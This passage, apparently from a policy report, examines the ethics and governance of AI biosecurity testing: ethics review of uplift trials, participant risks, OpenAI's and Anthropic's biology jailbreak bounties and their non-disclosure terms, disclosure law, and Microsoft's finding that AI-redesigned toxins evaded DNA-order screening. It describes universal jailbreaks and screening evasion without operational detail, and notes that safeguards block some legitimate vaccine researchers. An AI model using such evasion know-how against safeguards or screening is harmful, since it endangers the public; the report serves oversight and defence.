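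Active Site's listed funders were private, so it probably had no federal duty to seek review. It sought review anyway, which made its study easier for universities, funders and journals to accept. If federal rules had applied, an eight-week trial with laboratory work would not have qualified for the exemption for brief experiments.

It is less clear which rules applied to Scale AI and SecureBio's study. Their participants counted as subjects even if they were paid staff. The paper names no federal funder, so the Common Rule may not have applied. But some of the researchers were at the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, and universities often have their own rules for staff and students working on outside projects. Berkeley's board reviewed a much less risky study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), in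 which people recruited online chatted with AI models for about 40 minutes.

Experts in the SecureBio tests set a baseline by answering questions they had not seen before, with 15 to 30 minutes for each. Any question writer who also took the test became a research subject for that part of the work. Where the Common Rule applies, a document that covers only pay and privacy would not be enough for that part.

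State law can fill some of the gaps. Maryland, for example, requires all research with human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. An organiser who recruits online across the country can't assume that private funding exempts a study from those rules.

### What organisers may leave unsaid

Consent normally requires researchers to explain the purpose of a study, but organisers of biosecurity studies have reasons to be vague. Participants who know they stand in for attackers may work unusually hard, or may hold back to avoid making the AI look bad or alarming the public. A frank advertisement might also attract the few people who intend to cause harm.

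The Common Rule lets a board approve consent that omits or changes some of the usual information only if the study meets certain conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning risks no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. It must not be practicable without the omission or change, which must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must tell participants more afterwards where appropriate. If the study uses identifiable information, it must also be impracticable without using that information in identifiable form.

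An organiser could probably satisfy these conditions while hiding a hypothesis, such as which group the researchers expect to do better, but not while hiding a risk above the minimal level, because such a risk rules out the omission. Since 2018 the regulation has also required researchers to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Many reasonable people would want to know that a study is about biological weapons, even if the tasks are harmless, because their names would be linked to it.

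Active Site's advertisements show how little an organiser can mention when recruiting. Mercor's 2025 text described a study of how AI can help with laboratory teaching. It promised that participants would follow step-by-step protocols, whereas people in the trial had to find their own. The 2026 advertisements describe research into how beginners learn techniques and how AI might speed up biology. None of them mentions biosecurity. Nothing in the 2026 descriptions is false, and an applicant who searched for Active Site's name would soon find its work on misuse. The consent forms may also have been more explicit. But people who have already been interviewed and arranged eight weeks around a job will find it hard to reconsider if they learn something new from a form.

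OpenAI could not have been this discreet, because its participants researched weapons and their training in dual-use research made the purpose obvious. An organiser who sets harmless tasks can say less, but the argument for doing so is weak. An advertisement could state that the study examines the benefits and risks of AI in biology, leaving the hypothesis until the end of the study. That would tell applicants what kind of project they were joining without suggesting how they should behave.

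### Risks to the participants

Laboratory work carries a small physical risk, which training and supervision reduce. The other risks are less familiar to review boards.

Participants may find the material distressing. Berkeley's consent text for the 40-minute chatbot study warned people that they might see offensive or upsetting content and told them that they could report it with a button and stop without penalty. In the biosecurity studies, Active Site used a standard workload questionnaire and found similar levels of frustration and effort in both groups. Zhang's team used AI models to classify participants' written comments and found that AI help made signs of frustration and of feeling overwhelmed more common, though the estimates were very uncertain. Both measures concern the difficulty of the tasks, and neither team reports asking whether the subject itself troubled anyone.

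Red teamers are probably at greater risk than novices, because they do the work for longer and have to imagine what an attacker wants. Pendse and colleagues argued in the 2025 paper *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teamers' mental health is a neglected question of workplace safety. They looked for ways to protect red teamers in the practices of content moderators, conflict photographers, therapists and actors, who also spend long periods with disturbing material or in someone else's role. The paper covers red teaming in general. Biological testing is mostly technical text, which may be easier to bear than violent images, but a tester who gets dangerous help from a model may keep worrying about it, and an NDA may prevent them from talking about it with friends. An organiser can reduce that burden by naming someone to whom testers may speak freely.

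Other people may also find out, or assume, what a participant knows. Someone who spent 13 hours on a virology problem for a study is unlikely to be dangerous, but their participation could look bad to an employer or an immigration officer. Active Site gave participants pseudonyms and random identification codes. Zhang's team asked people to keep personal details out of their notes, but its paper lists the degrees of each of the ten people in the non-science group. Some of the combinations are unusual, and most of the group worked on site, so a colleague could probably recognise them. Summarising the degrees by broad field would have served readers equally well.

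A court can demand research records even if they use pseudonyms. In the United States, researchers can hold a certificate of confidentiality, which allows them to refuse most legal demands for identifiable research records. Federal health agencies issue these certificates automatically for the research they fund, and privately funded researchers can apply for one. Applying seems worthwhile for a study that records which named students asked an AI model about viruses.

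The monitoring that protects the public also intrudes on participants. Active Site's software tracked which applications people used, which documents they opened and how long they spent on each. Because the organisers supplied the devices, the tracking did not extend to participants' own phones or home computers. Participants also had to promise not to study the techniques in their free time, and those in the internet group not to use AI for help with the tasks. Active Site relied on trust and an exit survey to enforce these promises, and four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted in the survey to occasional use of AI for the study. Monitoring private devices would have caught more cheating, but a few lapses did not justify the added intrusion on privacy.

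Records can also reach people whom participants never met. MATS places early-career researchers with mentors, and its page *Active Site* offers fellows the chance to work on data from the 2026 trial, including chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys. Fellows must be able to recognise and handle sensitive information. Under the Common Rule, a consent form for a study that collects identifiable information must state whether researchers may later remove the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again. Chat logs are hard to anonymise fully because people mention their courses, friends and plans while they work.

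## OpenAI's biology bug bounty and the reach of non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI pays outsiders who can make its models answer forbidden biology questions, and its non-disclosure agreement covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. Anthropic asks for similar confidentiality in its own bounty. These terms are much broader than those of Scale AI's study, whose participants had to keep only the test questions secret. The bounty agreements keep attackers from learning jailbreaks that work, but they also restrict what the people who know most about how well the safeguards hold can say.

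### OpenAI's rounds become a standing programme

OpenAI announced the first round in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required the winner to find one prompt that, in a new chat, would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical hazards. That September, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required the prompt to avoid triggering moderation, the company's checks for forbidden content.

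For the next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions from ten to five and limited testing to Codex Desktop, the company's programming app. Clearing five questions is weaker evidence of a universal jailbreak than clearing ten, so the later prize may have been easier to win. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

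| Announced | Model in scope | Questions to clear | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not stated | $50,000 |

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced the separate rounds with a standing private programme that accepts applications at any time. It did not report whether anyone had won an earlier round. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until its testing period ended, after which only GPT-5.6 remained.

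OpenAI still listed these terms at the end of October and seems to have announced no change by early December. By then it had released GPT-6 Astra, a newer model outside the published scope. OpenAI had promised to tell participants about changes, so they may know of newer, unpublished targets. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, which may include the bounty.

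In November, OpenAI raised the top payment in its separate bounty for security flaws to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI pays less than a third of that for a universal biology jailbreak. The gap may reflect what security researchers can earn elsewhere more than the relative danger of the two kinds of flaw.

### How OpenAI chooses its bounty hunters

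People can join the programme by invitation or by application. OpenAI said in its 2025 and April 2026 announcements that it would invite people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". In 2025, applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Since July 2026, OpenAI has asked only for name, affiliation and experience. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and must sign the NDA if accepted.

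OpenAI has not explained how it compiled the vetted list or what it checks before accepting an applicant. It has not published the number of people admitted or refused, or said whether someone without an employer or university could be accepted. Of the five precautions it took with participants in its 2024 study, it mentions only the NDA in its bounty announcements, though it may make other checks privately.

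The bounty has no stated nationality rule either. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) described it as open to researchers worldwide. That is a fair reading, although the account requirement probably excludes people in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

Light vetting of applicants is easier to defend for this bounty than it would be for a research-only model, because the models in scope are already on sale and an attacker can try to break them without joining. Participants also get the list of questions and, presumably, some assurance that OpenAI won't close their accounts for asking them. A malicious participant could use that assurance as cover for months of probing, and could report one jailbreak while keeping another. Applicants with a public track record have a reputation to lose, but a track record is mainly evidence of skill rather than good intentions.

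People whom OpenAI turns down have few alternatives. Its public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaks and refers people interested in biological risk to the private campaigns.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic began paying for universal jailbreaks a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, as of August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for defeating an unreleased safety system. The company ran the program through HackerOne, which manages bounties for many firms.

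The system was an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make a model answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration version online and opened the challenge more widely. It drew 339 participants, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. An earlier version had withstood thousands of hours of invited testing, but this one was broken within days. Because Anthropic had changed the system between the two rounds, the result does not establish that open contests find more flaws.

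Anthropic has since returned to selecting participants. In 2025, it raised the reward to $25,000 and gave invited researchers early access to new classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Since March 2026, it has offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Accepted participants receive the test questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not publish how it vets them.

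Anthropic is more open about how it vets another group, the customers it allows to use its models without these classifiers. It reviews them by hand, looking at whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how they protect information. An amateur jailbreaker with no organisation could hardly meet those criteria, which may be why the bounty uses a model with the safeguards on.

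Anthropic's published terms are more detailed than OpenAI's. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak, the questions, details of the safeguards or models, the names of other participants, or anything else about the programme. The ban on sharing jailbreaks continues after Anthropic fixes them.

Anthropic treats people differently if they find ordinary security flaws, such as a badly configured server. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers those flaws and explicitly excludes red teaming of its models.

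| | Biology jailbreak found in the bounty | Security flaw in Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing it | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |
| Telling another company with the same flaw | Only with Anthropic's consent | Always allowed, and encouraged |

Some of this difference makes sense. A company can usually patch a server completely, but a small variation on an old jailbreak may still work. A jailbreak can also expose dangerous biological information. But these reasons don't justify keeping every jailbreak secret permanently, or explain why a finder isn't allowed to privately warn another developer.

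The obligations also fall mostly on participants. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever they submit, without a time limit, so it could publish a jailbreak that its discoverer must keep secret.

People who don't join can report universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The company mentions neither a reward nor an NDA for these reports.

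### How such an agreement works

The most important clause in an NDA defines the confidential information. Commercial agreements usually exclude facts that are already public, that the signer already knew, or that the signer worked out independently. This matters to a jailbreaker who has already spent several years developing techniques. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists these exclusions in its public terms, so an applicant should ask before signing whether they can still publish earlier work.

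The agreement should also state how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. Commercial NDAs often run for two to five years but protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Neither company publishes an end date. Anthropic's ban covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, so in at least some cases the duty evidently continues after the danger has passed.

If a signer breaks the agreement, the company can drop them from the programme, sue for its losses or ask a court for an injunction ordering them to stop. An injunction can restrain the person who leaked a jailbreak but won't stop everyone who has copied it. The company would find it hard to calculate its losses, and harder still to collect damages from a student in another country. For successful bug hunters, the chance of another reward is probably a stronger reason to keep quiet than the threat of a lawsuit.

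A non-disclosure agreement binds only those who sign it. Someone who has not signed can find the same jailbreak on the public model and disclose it without breaching the agreement. That person is still subject to the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid attempting jailbreaks.

### What US law protects anyway

Some disclosures are lawful whatever a tester has signed. Three protections are relevant to AI testing in the United States:

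| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Any individual, against claims under trade-secret law | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower rule | Any individual | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of advanced AI developers who work on the gravest risks | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or a responsible person inside the company |

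The trade-secrets act also requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with their employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue, but cannot recover the extra damages and legal fees that the act otherwise allows. It is unclear whether a bounty hunter counts as a contractor for this purpose. The immunity applies either way, but it protects against trade-secret claims and does not expressly cover breach of contract.

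These laws offer little protection to a bounty participant with an ordinary complaint. If a participant reports a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions and finds six months later that it still works, the trade-secrets act does not help, because a slow repair probably breaks no law. The SEC rule would apply only if the company had also misled investors, for example by telling them that nobody had broken its safeguards.

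SB 53 comes closest to protecting people who report biological risks, because they can report a danger without alleging a crime, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons. It also bars developers from using contracts to block such reports. But these protections are for employees, which bounty hunters are not. The same gap affects graders hired through an agency and consultants who red team for a few weeks. A court might refuse on public policy grounds to punish any of them for warning the government, but few people would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

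None of these laws gives testers a right to disclose information to the public. Instead, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of details they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years. OpenAI and Anthropic could describe their bounties in the same way.

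### Why developers want secrecy

An attacker can use a published universal jailbreak within minutes, without understanding why it works. The developer needs longer, because it has to reproduce the jailbreak, change its safeguards and check that the change has not blocked harmless users. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists among the risks of red teaming that revealing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. It recommends tight control of information and access, along with responsible disclosure.

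Anthropic regards universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk. Without one, a would-be weapon maker would have to defeat the safeguards again at each step.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help hackers, published in July 2026, gives a lower score to those kept confidential. The scale adds up scores for how much the technique helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A public jailbreak gets the full score for the last of these, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

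This is a reasonable way to describe today's risk, but it assumes that nobody else will find the technique. It also gives the developer an awkward incentive, because if a similar scale governed biology, an NDA would lower the severity score of a flaw that the developer had done nothing to repair. The draft allows assessors to raise a score when no early fix exists, which helps only if someone outside the company can request the increase.

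Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of models' training data, but that has little bearing on whether a participant may report that the safeguards failed.

### What secrecy costs

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of the main purposes of external red teaming, because outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. An NDA that covers every finding removes much of that benefit, because the public gets only the company's account of what the outsiders found. Both companies grade submissions at their own discretion, and a participant bound by such an NDA could not publicly dispute the grading if a developer announced that its bounty had produced no universal jailbreak.

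In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models because of a report of an alleged cybersecurity jailbreak, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. The security researcher Katie Moussouris, who claims to be the only outside expert to have read the report, disputes that it described a jailbreak.

Secrecy also makes it harder to fix flaws that several models share. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a technique that defeats one often has some effect on others. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found that even experienced researchers struggle to find the right place to send a report. Organisations that receive one do not pass it on by default, so reporters have to tell each affected company themselves. A bounty hunter who has signed Anthropic's agreement needs permission to do that. Someone in both Anthropic's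 and OpenAI's programmes who finds a jailbreak that works on Claude and GPT-5.6 would have to keep it confidential under both agreements.

Researchers may also stay away. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading companies' terms of service forbade most uninvited testing of released models. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the account of someone doing research in the public interest. Some researchers responded by picking safer topics or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. Others thought that having a friend at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its access programmes.

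This evidence dates from early 2024 and comes from informal discussions among the group and its colleagues. The group acknowledges that the evidence is skewed because it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. It supports the claim that deterrence happens but does not show how often, and nobody seems to have counted the researchers who declined a biology bounty because of its NDA.

The low expected pay and the NDA suggest that many qualified people would decline to apply. If a capable applicant had a 1% chance of winning OpenAI's top prize, a figure chosen only for illustration, their average winnings would be $500. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 round spent about 16 hours each, so a similar effort would earn about $31 an hour. Scale AI guaranteed its science participants $50 an hour. Academics would normally accept low pay in exchange for a paper, but the NDA prevents both winners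 and losers from publishing. People who jailbreak for fun or for their reputation couldn't talk about it either.

Bounty hunters also get less care than other testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for red teamers. OpenAI mentions neither mental health support nor informed consent in its bounty announcements, and it pays only bounty hunters who succeed.

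### Time limits, safe harbours and reports to government

Longpre and colleagues propose a compromise that security researchers already use. A researcher reports the flaw promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Confidentiality protects users while the company fixes the flaw, and the deadline puts pressure on the company to finish. The Frontier Model Forum's example for biological weaknesses allows 12 months.

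A fixed deadline is risky in biology because if the safeguards still fail on day 90, publishing the prompt gives it to attackers. Embarrassing the developer may not justify that. A participant could still help outsiders by publishing only that someone found a universal jailbreak, how many of the questions it succeeded on and how long the repair took. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it published its experts' times for two unnamed systems, but neither bounty's public terms let participants publish these details.

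Another option is to let the organiser review a draft before publication. The effect depends on whether the company may only remove hazardous details or may refuse consent altogether. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve the text. METR had the standing to insist on disclosing this condition, but a lone bounty hunter probably would not. A fairer clause would limit the review to hazards, set a deadline for objections and send disputes to someone outside the company.

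Safe harbours are meant for people who test AI without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, whether under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, or under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. Under the technical one, it would not close their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did so by mistake.

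These protections depend on a person's conduct, which anyone can judge afterwards, whereas background checks and vetted lists try to judge the person in advance. Relying on conduct loses little for models already on public sale, because vetting researchers does not keep attackers out. It would be a poor way to control access to a research-only model, because one dishonest user could cause harm before anyone examined what they had done.

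The protection a safe harbour offers also depends on who interprets it. Longpre and colleagues object to policies under which the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Anthropic's policy on security flaws, last updated in February 2025, still reserves that decision to the company. OpenAI went a little further by extending its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the group's proposal, though the group found the scope ambiguous. Companies cannot promise immunity from criminal prosecution, which only a government can grant.

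To reduce favouritism, the group suggests that universities and non-profits approve researchers on the developers' behalf. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta already uses the University of Michigan in a similar role for social media data. A university could check identity and affiliation as well as an AI company can, and it would have less reason to exclude critics as long as the company did not choose only friendly partners.

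*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection, and a common system that passes reports to every organisation affected. Such a system would suit biology if it were closed to the public, because a developer could then learn that its model shared a weakness with another without anyone publishing the prompt.

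Governments could receive such reports too. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreak severity, and that it had promised designated government partners earlier access to some future models. The company would still decide whether to tell officials about a particular flaw. A bounty agreement could change that in one sentence by letting participants report a biological jailbreak in confidence to the US or UK testing institute. Those institutes already handle models with reduced safeguards, so the extra risk would be small, and a participant whose jailbreak still worked after six months could report it to them.

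## Microsoft's protein-design red team and controlled access to its results

The bounty agreements cover almost everything a participant learns. When Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the checks on DNA orders, they instead sorted their results by how much each part might help an attacker. They published what they judged safe and gave the rest to a non-profit, which decides who may see it.

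Scientists who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. These companies check the customer's identity and use software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI design tools could rewrite a well-known toxin into thousands of new versions, most of which the software missed.

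The team later extended the test to 72 proteins and worked with four DNA companies to improve the software, according to Horvitz's summary, *The Paraphrase Project*. Wittmann, Horvitz and ten co-authors published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

After the repairs, the software caught 97% of the sequences that computers predicted to be most dangerous, the engineering news site GlobalSpec reported. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the repaired software a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools handled it without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. The team still expects this kind of screening to become less effective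 as design tools get better.

### Who learned of the weakness, and when

Horvitz borrowed the practice of keeping a flaw confidential until a repair is ready from computer security, as he explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Horvitz and three co-authors described the order of events in a podcast from Microsoft Research:

1. Horvitz asked DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their software on the rewritten toxin.
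2. Horvitz and Wittmann showed their report to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government.
3. They formed a response team of people who knew both the threats and the screening software.
4. In about July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in 10 countries, and told its members where to get the updated software.
5. In December 2024 the team released a public draft that left out many details.
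6. In October 2025 the Science paper restored much of what the draft had omitted.

People who could fix the software therefore learned of the problem before others did. The White House's biosecurity lead at the time read the report at the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this", according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

Consortium members outside the original group did not learn of the weakness for about nine months. The delay probably left few of them exposed, because Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. But that fix was for one toxin, and the team needed the following months to find out whether it worked for other toxins.

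Horvitz describes the first 10 months of work as confidential but does not say what the partners signed or mention background checks. The team apparently relied on the partners' positions. The partners ran screening at DNA companies, wrote the software or advised governments, and many had worked on biosecurity for years. This approach was quick and suited a problem that only a few dozen people could fix, but it would not suit a study that needs strangers. An outsider who found a similar weakness might not know whom to contact.

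The field has since made the arrangement more formal. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes the SBRC, a consortium of biosecurity groups that formed in 2024 and has written data-sharing agreements modelled on those in computer security. Its members have responded together to several possible weaknesses, including the one Microsoft found, and plan a standing working group. Coordination matters because the same weakness tends to affect several screening tools, much as one jailbreak can work on several companies' models.

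The team took far longer to decide what to publish than to make the repair. Wittmann recalls that it wrote its first paper within a month and extended it within two, then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to release. Some of the government agencies and experts it consulted wanted full openness so that other people could build defences. Others thought that nobody should share such information at all.

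The journal Science rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, The Tech reported, and the peer reviewers wanted details that the team had withheld. Horvitz then proposed a permanent gatekeeper, and the journal accepted. To Microsoft's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

### How the access scheme works

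The gatekeeper is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the study, explained on the podcast how the team sorted its material. For each item, the authors asked what harm someone might do with it, and whether publishing it would make that harm any easier than it already was. Much of the material passed this test, and the team published it. The rest went into three tiers:

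| Tier | Material | What it would save an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The rewritten protein sequences | The work of generating them |
| Middle | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | The work of finding out which ones pass |
| Highest | The computer code for the whole procedure | The work of building it |

The middle tier is more sensitive than the lowest for the same reason that marked answers are more sensitive than unmarked ones.

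A researcher who wants restricted material goes through these steps:

1. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. If the committee refuses, IBBIS sends the researcher a list of its reasons and invites a reply.
4. If the committee approves, the researcher signs a usage agreement written for the case, which includes non-disclosure terms.
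5. IBBIS releases the data.

The committee assumes that a scientist with a reason for asking should get access, and looks for grounds to refuse. Alexanian described this test as "what gets you out" rather than what gets you in. Applicants should have a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS borrowed this approach from DNA companies, which judge whether a customer's institution is legitimate, their identity is genuine and their stated purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

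IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation can take over the scheme if IBBIS can no longer run it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay permanently for storage and reviews. Horvitz modelled this arrangement on Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which is also funded by an endowment. He does not say how much Microsoft gave.

Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appears to have published how many people have applied or how many the committee has admitted or refused. In October 2025 Alexanian called the scheme a pilot and hoped that people who failed to get through would explain why. IBBIS was evidently still taking requests in July 2026, since Wittmann and colleagues deposited the sensitive data from their follow-up study there.

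If, say, 50 scientists have used the data to check the study, the scheme has done what the journal wanted. But if nobody has applied, or the committee has turned most people away, the restricted part is secret in practice, and readers have to trust the authors just as they would under an ordinary NDA. Publishing a yearly count of applications and refusals would show which is the case without revealing anything hazardous.

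### Vetting scientists for access to models

AI developers have a related problem, because safeguards that stop would-be attackers also block some vaccine researchers. OpenAI has acknowledged that these safeguards cause a lot of friction, and it now runs several programmes for scientists who need more than the public service allows.

The broadest covers OpenAI's ordinary models. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company sets out what an applicant must show:

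- a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and authority to apply for the organisation
- a biological research purpose that fits the institution's mission
- channels for reporting misconduct, and controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and "background checks where appropriate"
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and for watching over the programme

The organisation must report misuse or suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can end access without a refund. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the customer's credentials, unless the customer is a government body that cannot lawfully promise this.

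GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, has a separate programme. When the programme launched in April 2026, only business customers in the United States could apply. This limit was based on the organisation's location, not its scientists' citizenship. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

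Another route, Rosalind Biodefense, sponsors access for vetted outside developers building tools for pandemic preparedness (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the kinds of institution the company has in mind for biodefence work: government science teams, national laboratories, defence research bodies, "trusted academic groups", responsible companies and non-profits.

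| Scheme | What a successful applicant gets | Who can apply | What the organiser looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBBIS | Restricted data and code from published studies | Researchers | Identity, affiliation, intended use |
| OpenAI, biology research | Use of ordinary models for biology | Organisations | Identity, authority, purpose, internal controls |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | A specialised life-science model | Organisations | Public benefit, governance, secure access |
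| OpenAI, special access | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security, intended use |

None of OpenAI's programmes replaces the research-only models that testers need. In the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the models still block anything connected with weapons. A vaccine developer can work within that restriction, but a red teamer who wants to find out what an attacker could get from the model cannot. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, proposes separate access for the two groups. Verified researchers would get answers on dual-use subjects, but models would refuse the most hazardous questions from everyone except biosecurity specialists who pass a deeper check. Those specialists could then measure how much hazardous knowledge remains in a model after its developer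 has tried to remove it.

IBBIS vets the researcher, whereas OpenAI mostly vets the employer and leaves the employer to vet its staff. Anthropic's trouble with contractors, disclosed in August 2026, came from similar delegation. OpenAI asks for more than a vendor's assurance, since each customer must name someone answerable for insider risk. But applicants still supply much of the evidence by ticking boxes, which a dishonest or careless organisation can do as easily as a good one.

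OpenAI can watch how a customer uses a hosted model and cut off access the same day, but nobody can take back a file once a researcher has downloaded it from IBBIS. IBBIS therefore has more reason than OpenAI to be strict before granting access, yet its published requirements are lighter. That is defensible if, as the authors believe, the files would save an attacker only a modest amount of effort.

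### Who counts as a legitimate scientist

Neither Microsoft's description of the IBBIS scheme nor OpenAI's application form mentions a nationality rule, so a virologist in Nairobi can apply on the same terms as one in Boston. The two may not do equally well, because reviewers recognise some institutions more readily than others, and a committee that asks for a plausible purpose will find it easier to believe an applicant from a famous university.

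OpenAI's terms probably favour large organisations more. Amgen and Moderna, two of the first companies to work with GPT-Rosalind, can easily name an insider-threat lead and agree to cover legal claims. A five-person laboratory at a small college may have no such lead, and the college's lawyers may object to covering claims. An independent researcher has no organisation to apply through.

People who design such schemes know about the problem. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, Carter and Butchello (2026) want to balance security with fair access. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, is planning controlled access to its own AI system and wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get access. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers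 backed limits on a narrow band of new pathogen data, but said governments should not let such limits shut out researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

Fixed criteria make favouritism harder, but they also help a malicious applicant prepare. IBBIS accepts this tradeoff, publishing its requirements and explaining its refusals. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, would have passed an affiliation check in any case. The check is better suited to screening strangers with no connection to the field, and it leaves a record of who received what. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the researchers behind the February proposal, objects mainly to anonymous posting, which lets anyone download the data without a trace.

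Controlled access can also delay research. Biohub, a research organisation, may take up to 30 days to review a scientist's request to use restricted sequences or keywords on its platform, according to its *Request for Research Access* form. Someone replicating a published study can tolerate that wait, but it could be very harmful in the first month of an outbreak. A University of Virginia researcher considers this problem in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). An emergency route would help if the organiser set it up in advance.

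### Who pays the gatekeeper, and how long the secrets last

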